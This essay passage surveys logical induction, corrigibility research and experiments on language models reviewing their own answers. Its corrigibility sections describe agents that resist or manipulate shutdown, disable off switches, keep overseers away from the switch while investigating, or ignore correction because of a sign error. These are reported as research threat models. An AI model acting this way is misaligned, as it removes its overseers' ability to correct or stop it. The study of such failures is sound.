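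A trader can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose it follows from the theorems proved so far that at least one of two claims is true, but not which one. A share in a claim pays 1 dollar if the claim is true, and shares in these two are priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost 5 dollars together and must be worth at least 10 dollars.

A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues determine these possible gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the theorems revealed so far allow. Their logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical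 inductor.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Each day the algorithm adds more traders from a list of the efficient ones, holds each to a budget, and combines them into one large trader in which later entries count for less. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, so its total gain never reaches a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so none can.

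This looks circular, because the prices and the orders depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. They can then use a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader can buy only at a full dollar and sell only at zero, so it cannot profit. The algorithm only needs to find prices close to these.

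### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's credence in any claim converges. Suppose the price of some claim, which is the inductor's credence in it, kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader who never held more than one share could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader's gains would grow without limit, which is impossible under the logical induction criterion. The credence converges to 1 if the claim is provable, to 0 if its denial is, and to a value strictly in between if the axioms leave the claim undecided. Unlike Putnam's learner, who eventually stops changing her answer, a logical inductor may keep adjusting its credence forever, by smaller and smaller amounts.

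Many methods would eventually reach the right answer by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can reach it sooner. Consider a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof shows this for all inputs at once. Anyone can confirm it for a single input by running the program, but this takes longer and longer for later inputs. Suppose that the inductor's credence on day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 kept dropping below 0.99. A trader could then keep profiting by buying shares in those claims and waiting for the proofs. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its credence in each new case must approach 1 long before anyone has run the program on that input. When it can find no pattern, it learns the frequency instead, so its credence that a distant digit of π is a 7 ends up at about 0.1.

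She is also calibrated, in a qualified sense. If she gives a credence near 0.8 to infinitely many claims in a sequence, and the share of them that are true settles down, it settles near 80 per cent. But the share may never settle. Suppose a sequence has blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 claims, and in each block one unpredictable digit of π makes all the claims true or all of them false. A credence of 0.5 is right for each claim. But if the fourth block is true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 claims are true, and if the fifth is then false, at most 10 per cent of the first 11,111 are. Her record looks bad at both points, although she has made no avoidable mistake. Calibration alone also does not make her a good judge, because she could repair a poor record at 0.8 by giving that credence to claims she is sure of. The criterion rules this out where the frequencies settle, since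 no efficient method can then find a lasting bias in her credences.

### "My price today is below 0.8"

A logical inductor can have credences about its own credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to assign credence near 1 to true statements such as "my credence in this claim today is between 0.6 and 0.7", and credence near 0 to false ones, except when the credence being described is extremely close to either end of the range.

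This seems to lead to a paradox. Suppose she prices a new claim each day, "my price for this claim today is below 0.8". If she prices it at 0.7, it is true, and a trader who buys gains 30 cents a share. If she prices it at 0.8 or higher, it is false, and a trader who sells gains the full price, such as 90 cents a share at 0.9. A trader that could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other price would profit whatever price she set.

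The continuity requirement rules out that strategy. A trader that buys at 0.79 and sells at 0.81 must do neither at some price in between. Over time, traders can use narrower bands, and the reasoner's price gets closer to 0.8. Eventually it is so close that traders cannot tell in time whether it will fall below 0.8, which would make the claim true, or at or above 0.8, which would make it false.

The claims also turn out true at about the right rate. A trader who buys at 80 cents gains 20 cents when the claim is true and loses 80 when it is false, so she breaks even only if such claims are true four times in five. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the share of true claims returns to 80 per cent again and again, but not that it stays there. The reasoner therefore has a sensible credence in a claim about that same credence, as long as neither she nor the traders can act on its exact value.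 In a related move, Roush denied that rationality requires people to be certain of their own credences.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor's credence today comes to match the credence it expects to have later. If it could predict that it would be 90 per cent sure of a claim next month, it would already be about 90 per cent sure. This bears on Hume's argument, because if the bookkeeper foresaw that further rounds of self-doubt would lower her credence in 126 to 0.35, she could not reasonably hold 0.9 in the meantime. She would have to move to 0.35 at once or deny that the later doubts would be an improvement. Such a thinker may expect her reviews to change her mind, but she cannot predict in which direction.

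She also trusts her later self about particular claims. Supposing that she will one day have a credence above 0.95 in a claim, her credence in it now is at least about 0.95, even if she otherwise thinks it unlikely. This can't hold for every claim. Take the claim "tomorrow my credence in this claim will be below 0.5". If she supposes that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5 or more, the claim is certainly false, so her credence on that supposition should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by blurring the threshold, so that a later credence counts as "above 0.5" by degrees across a narrow band. She then trusts her later credences except where a claim depends on their precise values.

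None of this breaks Löb's theorem, because she has not proved that her later beliefs will be true. Similarly, if the axioms she relies on are consistent, she becomes nearly certain that no proof of up to a million symbols leads to a contradiction. The same holds for any computable limit, even one that grows very fast from day to day. But her credence that no proof of *any* length leads to a contradiction stays below 1. She would treat the year-end program the same way. Suppose that it never halts and that no proof can show this. Her credence that it will ever halt does not approach 0, but her credence on day n that it will halt within, say, 2ⁿ steps does, so she has good reason to stop waiting for it.

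### What the guarantees leave out

No general method can calculate when a logical inductor's errors will end. Suppose one could give, for every provable claim and every margin, a day after which the claim's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any given claim is provable by searching for a proof while checking the claim's price against those margins. If the claim is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles below 1, so it is eventually outside some margin after the day given for that margin. But no method can decide provability for every claim, for much the same reason that no method can decide whether every program halts.

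The theorems therefore guarantee no more about any given day than Putnam's definition did. One can replace the prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and the sequence will still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues hope the theory will guide the design of practical methods, but they do not offer the algorithm as one. It finds its prices by brute-force search, and they describe its running time as "abysmal". It also cannot focus its effort on the claims that matter for a decision. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, accordingly calls it a partial solution.

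Logical induction also addresses a different doubt from the bookkeeper's. She worries about slips in a calculation she has finished, whereas a logical inductor is uncertain about calculations it has not finished. The theorems assume that the process that reveals the proofs never errs and that the inductor computes its prices correctly. Slips on finitely many days would do no lasting harm. But if the inductor kept making them at a steady rate, as von Neumann's parts do, the guarantees would not hold without some protection like his votes.

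*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) later extended the approach from belief to action. It considers agents that face a series of decisions without being able to work out everything that follows from what they know. The decisions may be bets on digits of π or games against opponents who predict the agent. Each hypothesis comes with advice and a promised reward for following it. Roughly, a rational agent of this kind follows the hypotheses whose advice has delivered the promised rewards, and it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often. It therefore never rejects a hypothesis for good. This gives it further chances to discover that a rejection was wrong, but it also has to keep retesting hypotheses it was right to reject.

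## Agents designed to doubt their own design

A logical inductor can doubt almost any claim, but never the rule it uses to set its prices. Its designers might well doubt that rule, since they could have made a mistake in it. Programmers face this problem when they build an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. If they give the agent the wrong goal, they will want to correct it, but the agent may have reason to stop them.

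*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and it builds new agents only if they are corrigible too. An agent with a fixed goal normally has the opposite incentives. If its goal is to make paperclips and the programmers replace that goal, there will be fewer paperclips, so the agent counts the change as a loss. Even if it knows that the programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still ranks outcomes by the goal it has.

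Programmers could penalise the agent for deceiving them, but it would then have a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction in the first place.

### The shutdown button

"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the problem, in which the programmers have a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent should shut down if they press the button, but it should not prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it. It should also make sure that any agents it builds obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

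Suppose an agent values its normal work at 10 and shutting down at 0, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Its expected value is 5. If it can make sure they never press the button by giving up 1 unit of value, its expected value rises to 9, so it has a reason to interfere. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by provoking them into pressing the button.

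Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed making the agent indifferent. If it shuts down, it gets credit for whatever it would have expected to achieve otherwise, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that one version of this rule removes both of the incentives above, but they find two faults in it. The agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey the button. It also has a strange incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore expects 10 if the button stays unpressed, and the rule gives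 it credit for 10 if the arm presses it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked, is confident that AI alignment is difficult. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* traces much of that confidence to the institute's research on this problem. Failed attempts are some evidence of difficulty, but Soares and colleagues expected a successful theory to look nothing like theirs.

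### The hard problem

An indifferent agent shuts down because the rule makes up for what it would lose, and it need not assign any probability to its goal being wrong. Soares and colleagues would have preferred a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but they said nobody was close to describing one formally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author, calls this the hard problem of corrigibility.

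Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that shares its programmers' belief that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it should ask before doing anything drastic or strange. If it calculates that an action would be extremely good, it should suspect the calculation and consult the programmers. If it then calculates what they would tell it, it should suspect that calculation too. According to Arbital, the doubt it needs "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

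Doubt about one's own design is hard to formalise because the usual theories of rational choice handle doubt by summing over possibilities. Many also treat the agent as separate from the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic" and notes that they tend not to model reasoning about themselves. Such an agent has no natural way to represent a fault in its own design.

Yudkowsky hopes that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same whether aliens were building an AI or one AI was building another. But a system that seemed corrigible while weak might behave differently once it became more capable, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for this in advance. Arbital therefore recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, even in an agent that seems to have this core.

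### The off-switch game

Ordinary uncertainty can still give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she values. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to her with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, it expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.1. If it waits for an overseer who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot expects 0.7. If she makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

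0.7 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × (−2) = 0.57

That is still much better than acting without asking, which is worth 0.1. For an error rate e, waiting is worth 0.7 − 1.3e, so the robot does better to act without asking once e exceeds about 46 per cent.

The robot defers because it treats her decision as evidence. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a press of the switch lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.7 to about 0.21, so the robot expects acting to do more harm than good. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.05. If she errs more than 46 per cent of the time, her decisions are so close to random that the robot still expects acting to do more good than harm after she presses the switch.

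How much human error the robot can tolerate depends on how unsure it is. If it gave the action a probability of 0.99 of being good, acting alone would be worth 0.97, and waiting for the human would be better only if the human's error rate were below about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences should defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

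A robot should not always defer to a person who wants to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn designers against simply adding uncertainty to make a robot more obedient, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants will be less useful.

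Doubt about the overseer's error rate affects this decision only by changing the robot's average estimate of that rate. Suppose the robot thinks her rate is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent. Waiting is worth 0.57 if the rate is 10 per cent and 0.05 if it is 50 per cent, an average of 0.31. It would be worth the same if the robot were sure the rate was 30 per cent. Doubts about those odds also average out, as the bookkeeper's layers of probability did. A robot that doubts its estimate of the overseer, and doubts that doubt, therefore makes the same decision as one with a single fixed estimate equal to the average.

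This assumes that the overseer's error rate does not depend on whether the action is good, and that the robot has only one decision to make. If it had many, it would have a reason to defer the first few times, to find out which error rate was right. But the robot can still sum over these doubts, so they do not solve the hard problem.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human values only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. In the example above, a robot that could find out for certain whether the action was good would expect 0.7 from deciding alone, which is 0.13 more than it would expect from deferring to an overseer who errs 10 per cent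 of the time. It would therefore have a reason to keep her away from the switch while it investigated.

Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, illustrates this kind of doubt with an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he did not. The agent has a reason to study history. If it reads everything available and ends up 90 per cent sure that Oswald did it, it will value cake at 8.2, just like an agent that was never in doubt about cake's value. An agent that has learned all it can about what people want likewise acts on an average, and its remaining doubt gives it no reason to defer to anyone. It may also foresee this outcome and start resisting shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital describes an extreme case in which an advanced agent takes its programmers apart molecule by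 molecule to extract everything they could teach it.

Designers cannot avoid this by building an agent that learns nothing about people's values from their behaviour, because such an agent would also learn nothing from people pressing the switch.

If programmers gave an agent the right way to learn, it no longer needs to defer once it knows what people want, and obeying a fallible overseer would only make things worse, as in the case of the toddler. But programmers want a shutdown button mainly in case they gave it the wrong way to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* observes that nobody realistically expects to build an AI that can safely run things by itself on the first try, or even the thousandth.

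*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the programmers do make a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a general model of agents that learn a person's goals from what she does. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has and tells the agent what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the agent values the −50 outcome at +54.

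The faulty agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes this action whatever the human says. In 5 per cent of cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since the other outcomes are worth at most 2, the human loses on average however she plays. Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. The agent is unsure what she values and updates on her instructions as a good learner should, but it interprets them with a mistaken formula. None of the possibilities it considers includes that mistake, so it can never learn of it.

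A self-test can miss such mistakes too. In one proposal, the agent obeys a human for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts her instructions. If the model predicts badly, the agent keeps deferring to her after the trial. Carey imagines an agent that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. Whenever the human orders the better action, the agent records a correct prediction. It finishes the trial with a perfect score and then performs the worse action every time, even if the better action is to shut down.

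*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. The agent must have learned what the human values, it must be able to control whether it shuts down, the human must never ask it to shut down needlessly, and it must know everything the human has observed. The first condition rules out Carey's faulty agent, but it also rules out many of the situations where people would most want the shutdown button to work.

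### An outside view of oneself

The researcher Alex Turner has suggested that a corrigible agent should judge its reasoning by how often such reasoning goes wrong. He compares this to a person who becomes convinced that he could help everyone by seizing power. Historically, people who think this way have usually done terrible things, so he should refrain even if he can find no flaw in his own case.

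An AI system could get such a track record by simulating itself. Suppose an AI assistant feels certain that its boss wants it to wipe his computer. Before wiping it, the assistant simulates itself working for 1,000 imaginary bosses, whose wishes it knows because it made them up. It becomes equally certain that the boss wants this in 50 of the simulations, but it is right in only 5 of those. It should therefore leave the computer alone. This works like Roush's calibration curve, but with simulated cases instead of past ones.

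The simulated bosses, however, come from the assistant's own picture of people. If it wrongly assumes that people care only about results and never about how they are achieved, all 1,000 bosses will share that trait, and the assistant will appear to understand them very well. Turner's assistant also leaves the outside view out of the simulations, so it never tests that part of its reasoning. It could include the outside view to a limited depth, but Turner leaves open whether the results would approach a fixed point as the depth increased. He offers the idea as a description of corrigible reasoning, not as a design, and he doubts that anyone could program it directly. Among other things, the agent would have to know which situations count as similar to its own.

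### Feedback at every level

If an agent's picture of people may be wrong, people need a way to correct it. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski assumes that no feedback can be fully trusted. People mislabel some examples of good behaviour, and they would also make mistakes when explaining how a system should interpret their labels. Designers cannot write a perfect loss function (the formula that scores how badly a system is doing) for any level of its learning either. Demski therefore wants a system that learns what people value, learns how to learn this, and so on, with every level open to revision.

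Nobody can give feedback on infinitely many levels. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* proposes that the system apply what it learns at one level to the others, because if the higher levels stayed very uncertain, it could hardly learn anything at the lower ones. People should also be able to say how sure they are of their feedback, and the system should be able to reinterpret feedback it has already received. Suppose an overseer has marked a thousand of the system's answers, and it later learns that she is too generous to long ones. It can then discount her marks on the long answers. If someone shows that it has discounted them too heavily, it can restore part of their weight.

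People should also be able to correct how the system reached an answer, even if the answer is right. The easiest way to build this would be to add a separate part that supervises the rest of the system, but nothing would supervise that part. Any part that supervises must also be supervised in the same way, and how to build such a system remains an open problem. Demski examined one candidate design and concluded that it did not meet his requirement about reinterpreting feedback.

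The proposal suits an agent whose first interpretation of feedback is roughly right, because the agent can use later feedback to improve that interpretation. The proposal offers less protection against mistakes like the sign error in Carey's example. A system that initially took every complaint as praise would also misread complaints about how it read complaints. It could revise its interpretation at every level, but the revisions might still be in the wrong direction.

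### Reflecting with the mind one has

A reasoner has to start somewhere, even if it may later revise its starting point. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky asks why he believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but this is evidence only if the future will be like the past, and he believes that because it always has been. He concludes, and repeats in *My Kind of Reflection*, that it is all right to use induction to judge whether induction will keep working. A person should examine her methods of reasoning with all her abilities, including those methods themselves, because she has no other mind to use.

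This is a reasonable reply to someone who demands that we justify our reasoning without using any. But bad methods can support themselves in the same way. For example, someone who expects every pattern to reverse might notice that this policy has always failed and conclude that it is about to start working.

Worley (2021) raises a related difficulty in *The Problem of the Criterion*. If a person says something is 3 inches long because she measured it with a ruler, we can ask how she knows the ruler is accurate, and then how she knows her test of the ruler is any good. She seems to need a criterion to pick out true beliefs, but she can't trust a criterion unless she already knows something to test it against.

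In the discussion that followed, Demski objected that Worley had combined four separate questions:

- how to answer a sceptic who demands certainty
- how to justify beliefs without circles, endless chains or unsupported starting points
- how people and animals in fact come to know things
- what we ought to believe

Demski agrees with the sceptic that nothing is certain, but thinks probabilities are good enough. He thinks the second demand is impossible to meet, because any set of beliefs must contain circular reasoning, an endless chain of reasons or a belief that nothing supports. He thinks Yudkowsky is right to accept some circular reasoning, but notes that Yudkowsky gives no test for distinguishing good circles from bad ones. Worley conceded that his essay had conflated some of these issues, but still held that all knowledge rests on assumptions chosen for a purpose.

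Demski also points out that a reasoner that cannot justify what it knows does not lose that knowledge, and by default goes on working as before. An agent that can rewrite itself is at greater risk, because it might delete whatever it failed to justify. Demski thinks that probabilistic self-trust largely avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to proof. This would help keep an agent stable, but stability is a disadvantage if the agent's design is wrong. Carey's faulty agent would still approve of its plan however much it reflected, because it would judge the plan by the formula with the wrong sign.

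### Obedience that does not depend on doubt

Another approach is to make correction work even if the agent sees no reason for it. In one version of Carey's example, the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working agent obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty agent ignores the first order but has to obey the second, so it earns 0. The average is 0.9, whereas without the hard-coding the human was bound to lose.

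That solution fails if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where she could shut it down, because it will take that route. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override everything else. The agent should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest of its design is wrong. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't construct such an agent. Like the last voting part in von Neumann's machine, the module would have to be reliable without correction from the other parts.

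*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single stream of reward cannot be corrigible in every setting. One difficulty arises when an action would permanently replace all the agent's later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could normally earn. The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent considers a lower reward only to choose between options that tie on all the higher ones, so no gain on its task could compensate for even a small loss of safety. But the designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, and a sign error could make the agent prioritise reducing safety over everything else.

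*Corrigibility Transformation*, from a 2026 machine-learning conference, offers a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes through designated channels, without making the agent worse at its task. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent such changes without giving anything up. If the agent's reward depends on these predictions, it gains nothing by actually preventing a change. Such an agent will let its programmers correct the mistakes they notice. But it is no more suspicious of its own design than an indifferent agent is, so it may not help them find the mistakes they missed.

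## Language models that review their own answers

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, including a question. A user or another program can give the model its own answer and ask it to check that answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information between answering and reviewing. A model that changes its answer in effect treats the first one as a mistake. If the first answer was right, this is a false alarm, and the new answer is usually wrong.

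### Accuracy from round to round

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what should happen when a model reviews its answers repeatedly. Their rule uses the keep rate, which they call the confidence level, and the repair rate, which they call the critique score. The bookkeeper's repeated checks followed the same rule, and the correction to Hume's argument applied it to levels of doubt instead of rounds of review.

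Accuracy therefore tends to

repair / (1 − keep + repair)

Two invented models show how differently repeated review can turn out:

| Keep rate | Repair rate | Accuracy at the start | After one review | After two | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.749 | 0.857 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.572 | 0.5 |

In its first review, the model in the lower row corrects 6 wrong answers per hundred questions but changes 14 right ones to wrong. If it had started at 40 per cent accuracy, correcting the same share of its wrong answers and spoiling the same share of its right ones would have raised its accuracy to 44 per cent. A review raises accuracy when it is below the limit and lowers it when it is above.

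This makes review risky for a model that is already good. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that a model starting at 75 per cent accuracy improves only if its repair rate is more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils. For a model starting at 95 per cent, the repair rate must be more than 19 times that share. Such a model will therefore lose accuracy if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it repairs every mistake.

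In an early experiment in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4, since superseded by newer models, review its answers to 200 school maths problems. Its right answers fell from 191 to 183, and they concluded that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. Reitich points out that the repair rate can't be worked out from these totals. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 may have repaired none and spoiled eight, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17.

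### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models and eight sets of questions, though not in every combination. They estimated a model's starting accuracy and its two rates from a single review, used these to predict how accuracy would change, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. They report that the curves matched closely and that accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. However, they show the match in graphs and do not say how large the errors were. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B at various values from 0 to 100 per cent, its accuracy always moved to the same final level. When they prompted this model with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school maths fell towards a limit below its starting point. All of these models, including GPT-4 Turbo, have since been superseded.

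The theory assumes that the two rates stay the same from round to round. This is reasonable for a single question, because in the experiments the model received only its previous answer, with no indication of the round. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) makes the same assumption for each problem separately. But the average rates for a set of questions can change even if the rates for each question do not.

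Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100 and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 40 mistakes, 20 are slips, each of which it repairs with probability 0.6 in each round, and 20 come from a misunderstanding that it never repairs. In the first round it repairs 12 of the 40 mistakes, a rate of 0.3. In the second round it repairs about 5 of the remaining 28, because only 8 of them are slips, whereas at a constant rate of 0.3 it would repair about 8. Its accuracy approaches 80 per cent, not the 100 per cent that the formula gives.

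Yang and colleagues did check this assumption and found the rates nearly constant, but they report the check only for Llama3-8B. Figures from Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, allow a rough test on three other superseded models. Li gave each model 500 school maths problems and had it review the answers it got wrong. The last column below shows what three rounds would achieve if the repair rate from the single review stayed constant and the model never lost an answer it had repaired:

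| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Repaired in one review | Repaired within three rounds | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 42.1% |

A constant rate of repair per round fits GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fairly well, although Li worded the prompts for repeated reviews differently from the prompt for a single review. It does not fit DeepSeek-Chat, which made almost all its repairs in the first round. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" mistakes. Of GPT-3.5's errors, 62 per cent were miscalculations, while 77 per cent of DeepSeek-Chat's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

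This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The models classified their own errors, and Li does not report how often they repaired each type. With only 30 mistakes in the sample, DeepSeek-Chat's true repair rate could be from 6 to 35 per cent, so it may not be lower than the other models' rates.

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its mistakes when asked whether its solution was correct, yet it corrected almost three times as many. Presumably it solved the problem again without repeating the mistake or noticing it. A model can therefore correct a mistake without judging that it made one.

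Constant rates also cannot explain accuracy that rises and then falls, because they move accuracy steadily towards a limit whenever the keep rate is higher than the repair rate. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models, most of them small, the same questions in multiple-choice and open form, and let the models review their answers for up to five rounds. On open questions, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell, because the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the models changed few answers, right or wrong, so they kept their right answers but seldom corrected a wrong first choice.

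These models could see all their earlier answers, so the rates had more opportunity to change than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models became worse at judging their answers over successive rounds, and that their corrections usually broke more answers than they fixed. The formula seems to predict the next round or two well, but the limit it predicts is much less certain.

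The rates also depend on what else the model receives. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material that another model had written to help. A keep rate measured in one setting may therefore not predict the same model's keep rate in another.

### Reviews without new information

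The largest of these comparisons is by Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who tested 29 models with published weights on three tasks. A review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on school maths, and in 9 of 26 on whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang's counts give the rates below, and the last column applies the formula to them:

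| Model and task | Accuracy before | Keep rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 79.5% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86.1% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 88.2% | 87% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, maths | 92.5% | 0.97 | 0.27 | 92.2% | 91% |

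The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The smaller model changed more than three times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers to begin with that its score still rose 26 points, while the larger model's score fell by one point.

Some of these figures probably reflect the test as much as the model. A starting accuracy of 17 per cent is very low for school maths, and Zhang warns that the rules for extracting a model's answer can affect the results. A length limit also cut short about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right answers both before and after its review, because it kept its answer whenever it had to choose between keeping and changing it.

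The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to review the same first answers on the reading task. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Instructions that pressed the models to switch made more right answers wrong than they corrected wrong ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a stronger model but also since superseded, abandoned 4 of 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?", while more compliant models abandoned none. With only 20 cases, GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent.

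People gain more than language models from reviewing their own answers under the same conditions. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models a maths problem with an answer that might be wrong, and asked which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer. Both the people and the models then saw their choices again and could revise them. The people's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 per cent, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. These five models have been superseded, but the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

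The models could distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones to some extent, since they revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often, but they had trouble finding better answers. When the researchers told them that a choice was wrong, they picked the right one between 17 and 41 per cent of the time. Guessing among the other three choices would have succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The two models that did worst presumably often repeated the choice they had just been told was wrong.

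Tao and colleagues explain their results by the principle that a review cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. This holds for a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion she can from the question, like the ideal observer who reconsiders the same glimpse of two striped patches. A bounded reasoner may have missed something that a second look can catch. The people in the experiment also received no outside information, but they improved, as did many of Zhang's models, so the principle cannot be the whole explanation.

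### Corrections within a chain of thought

Many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often recheck their steps without being asked. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied this by planting mistakes. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could follow the mistake to a wrong answer, point out the mistake and recover, or continue as if the step had not been altered.

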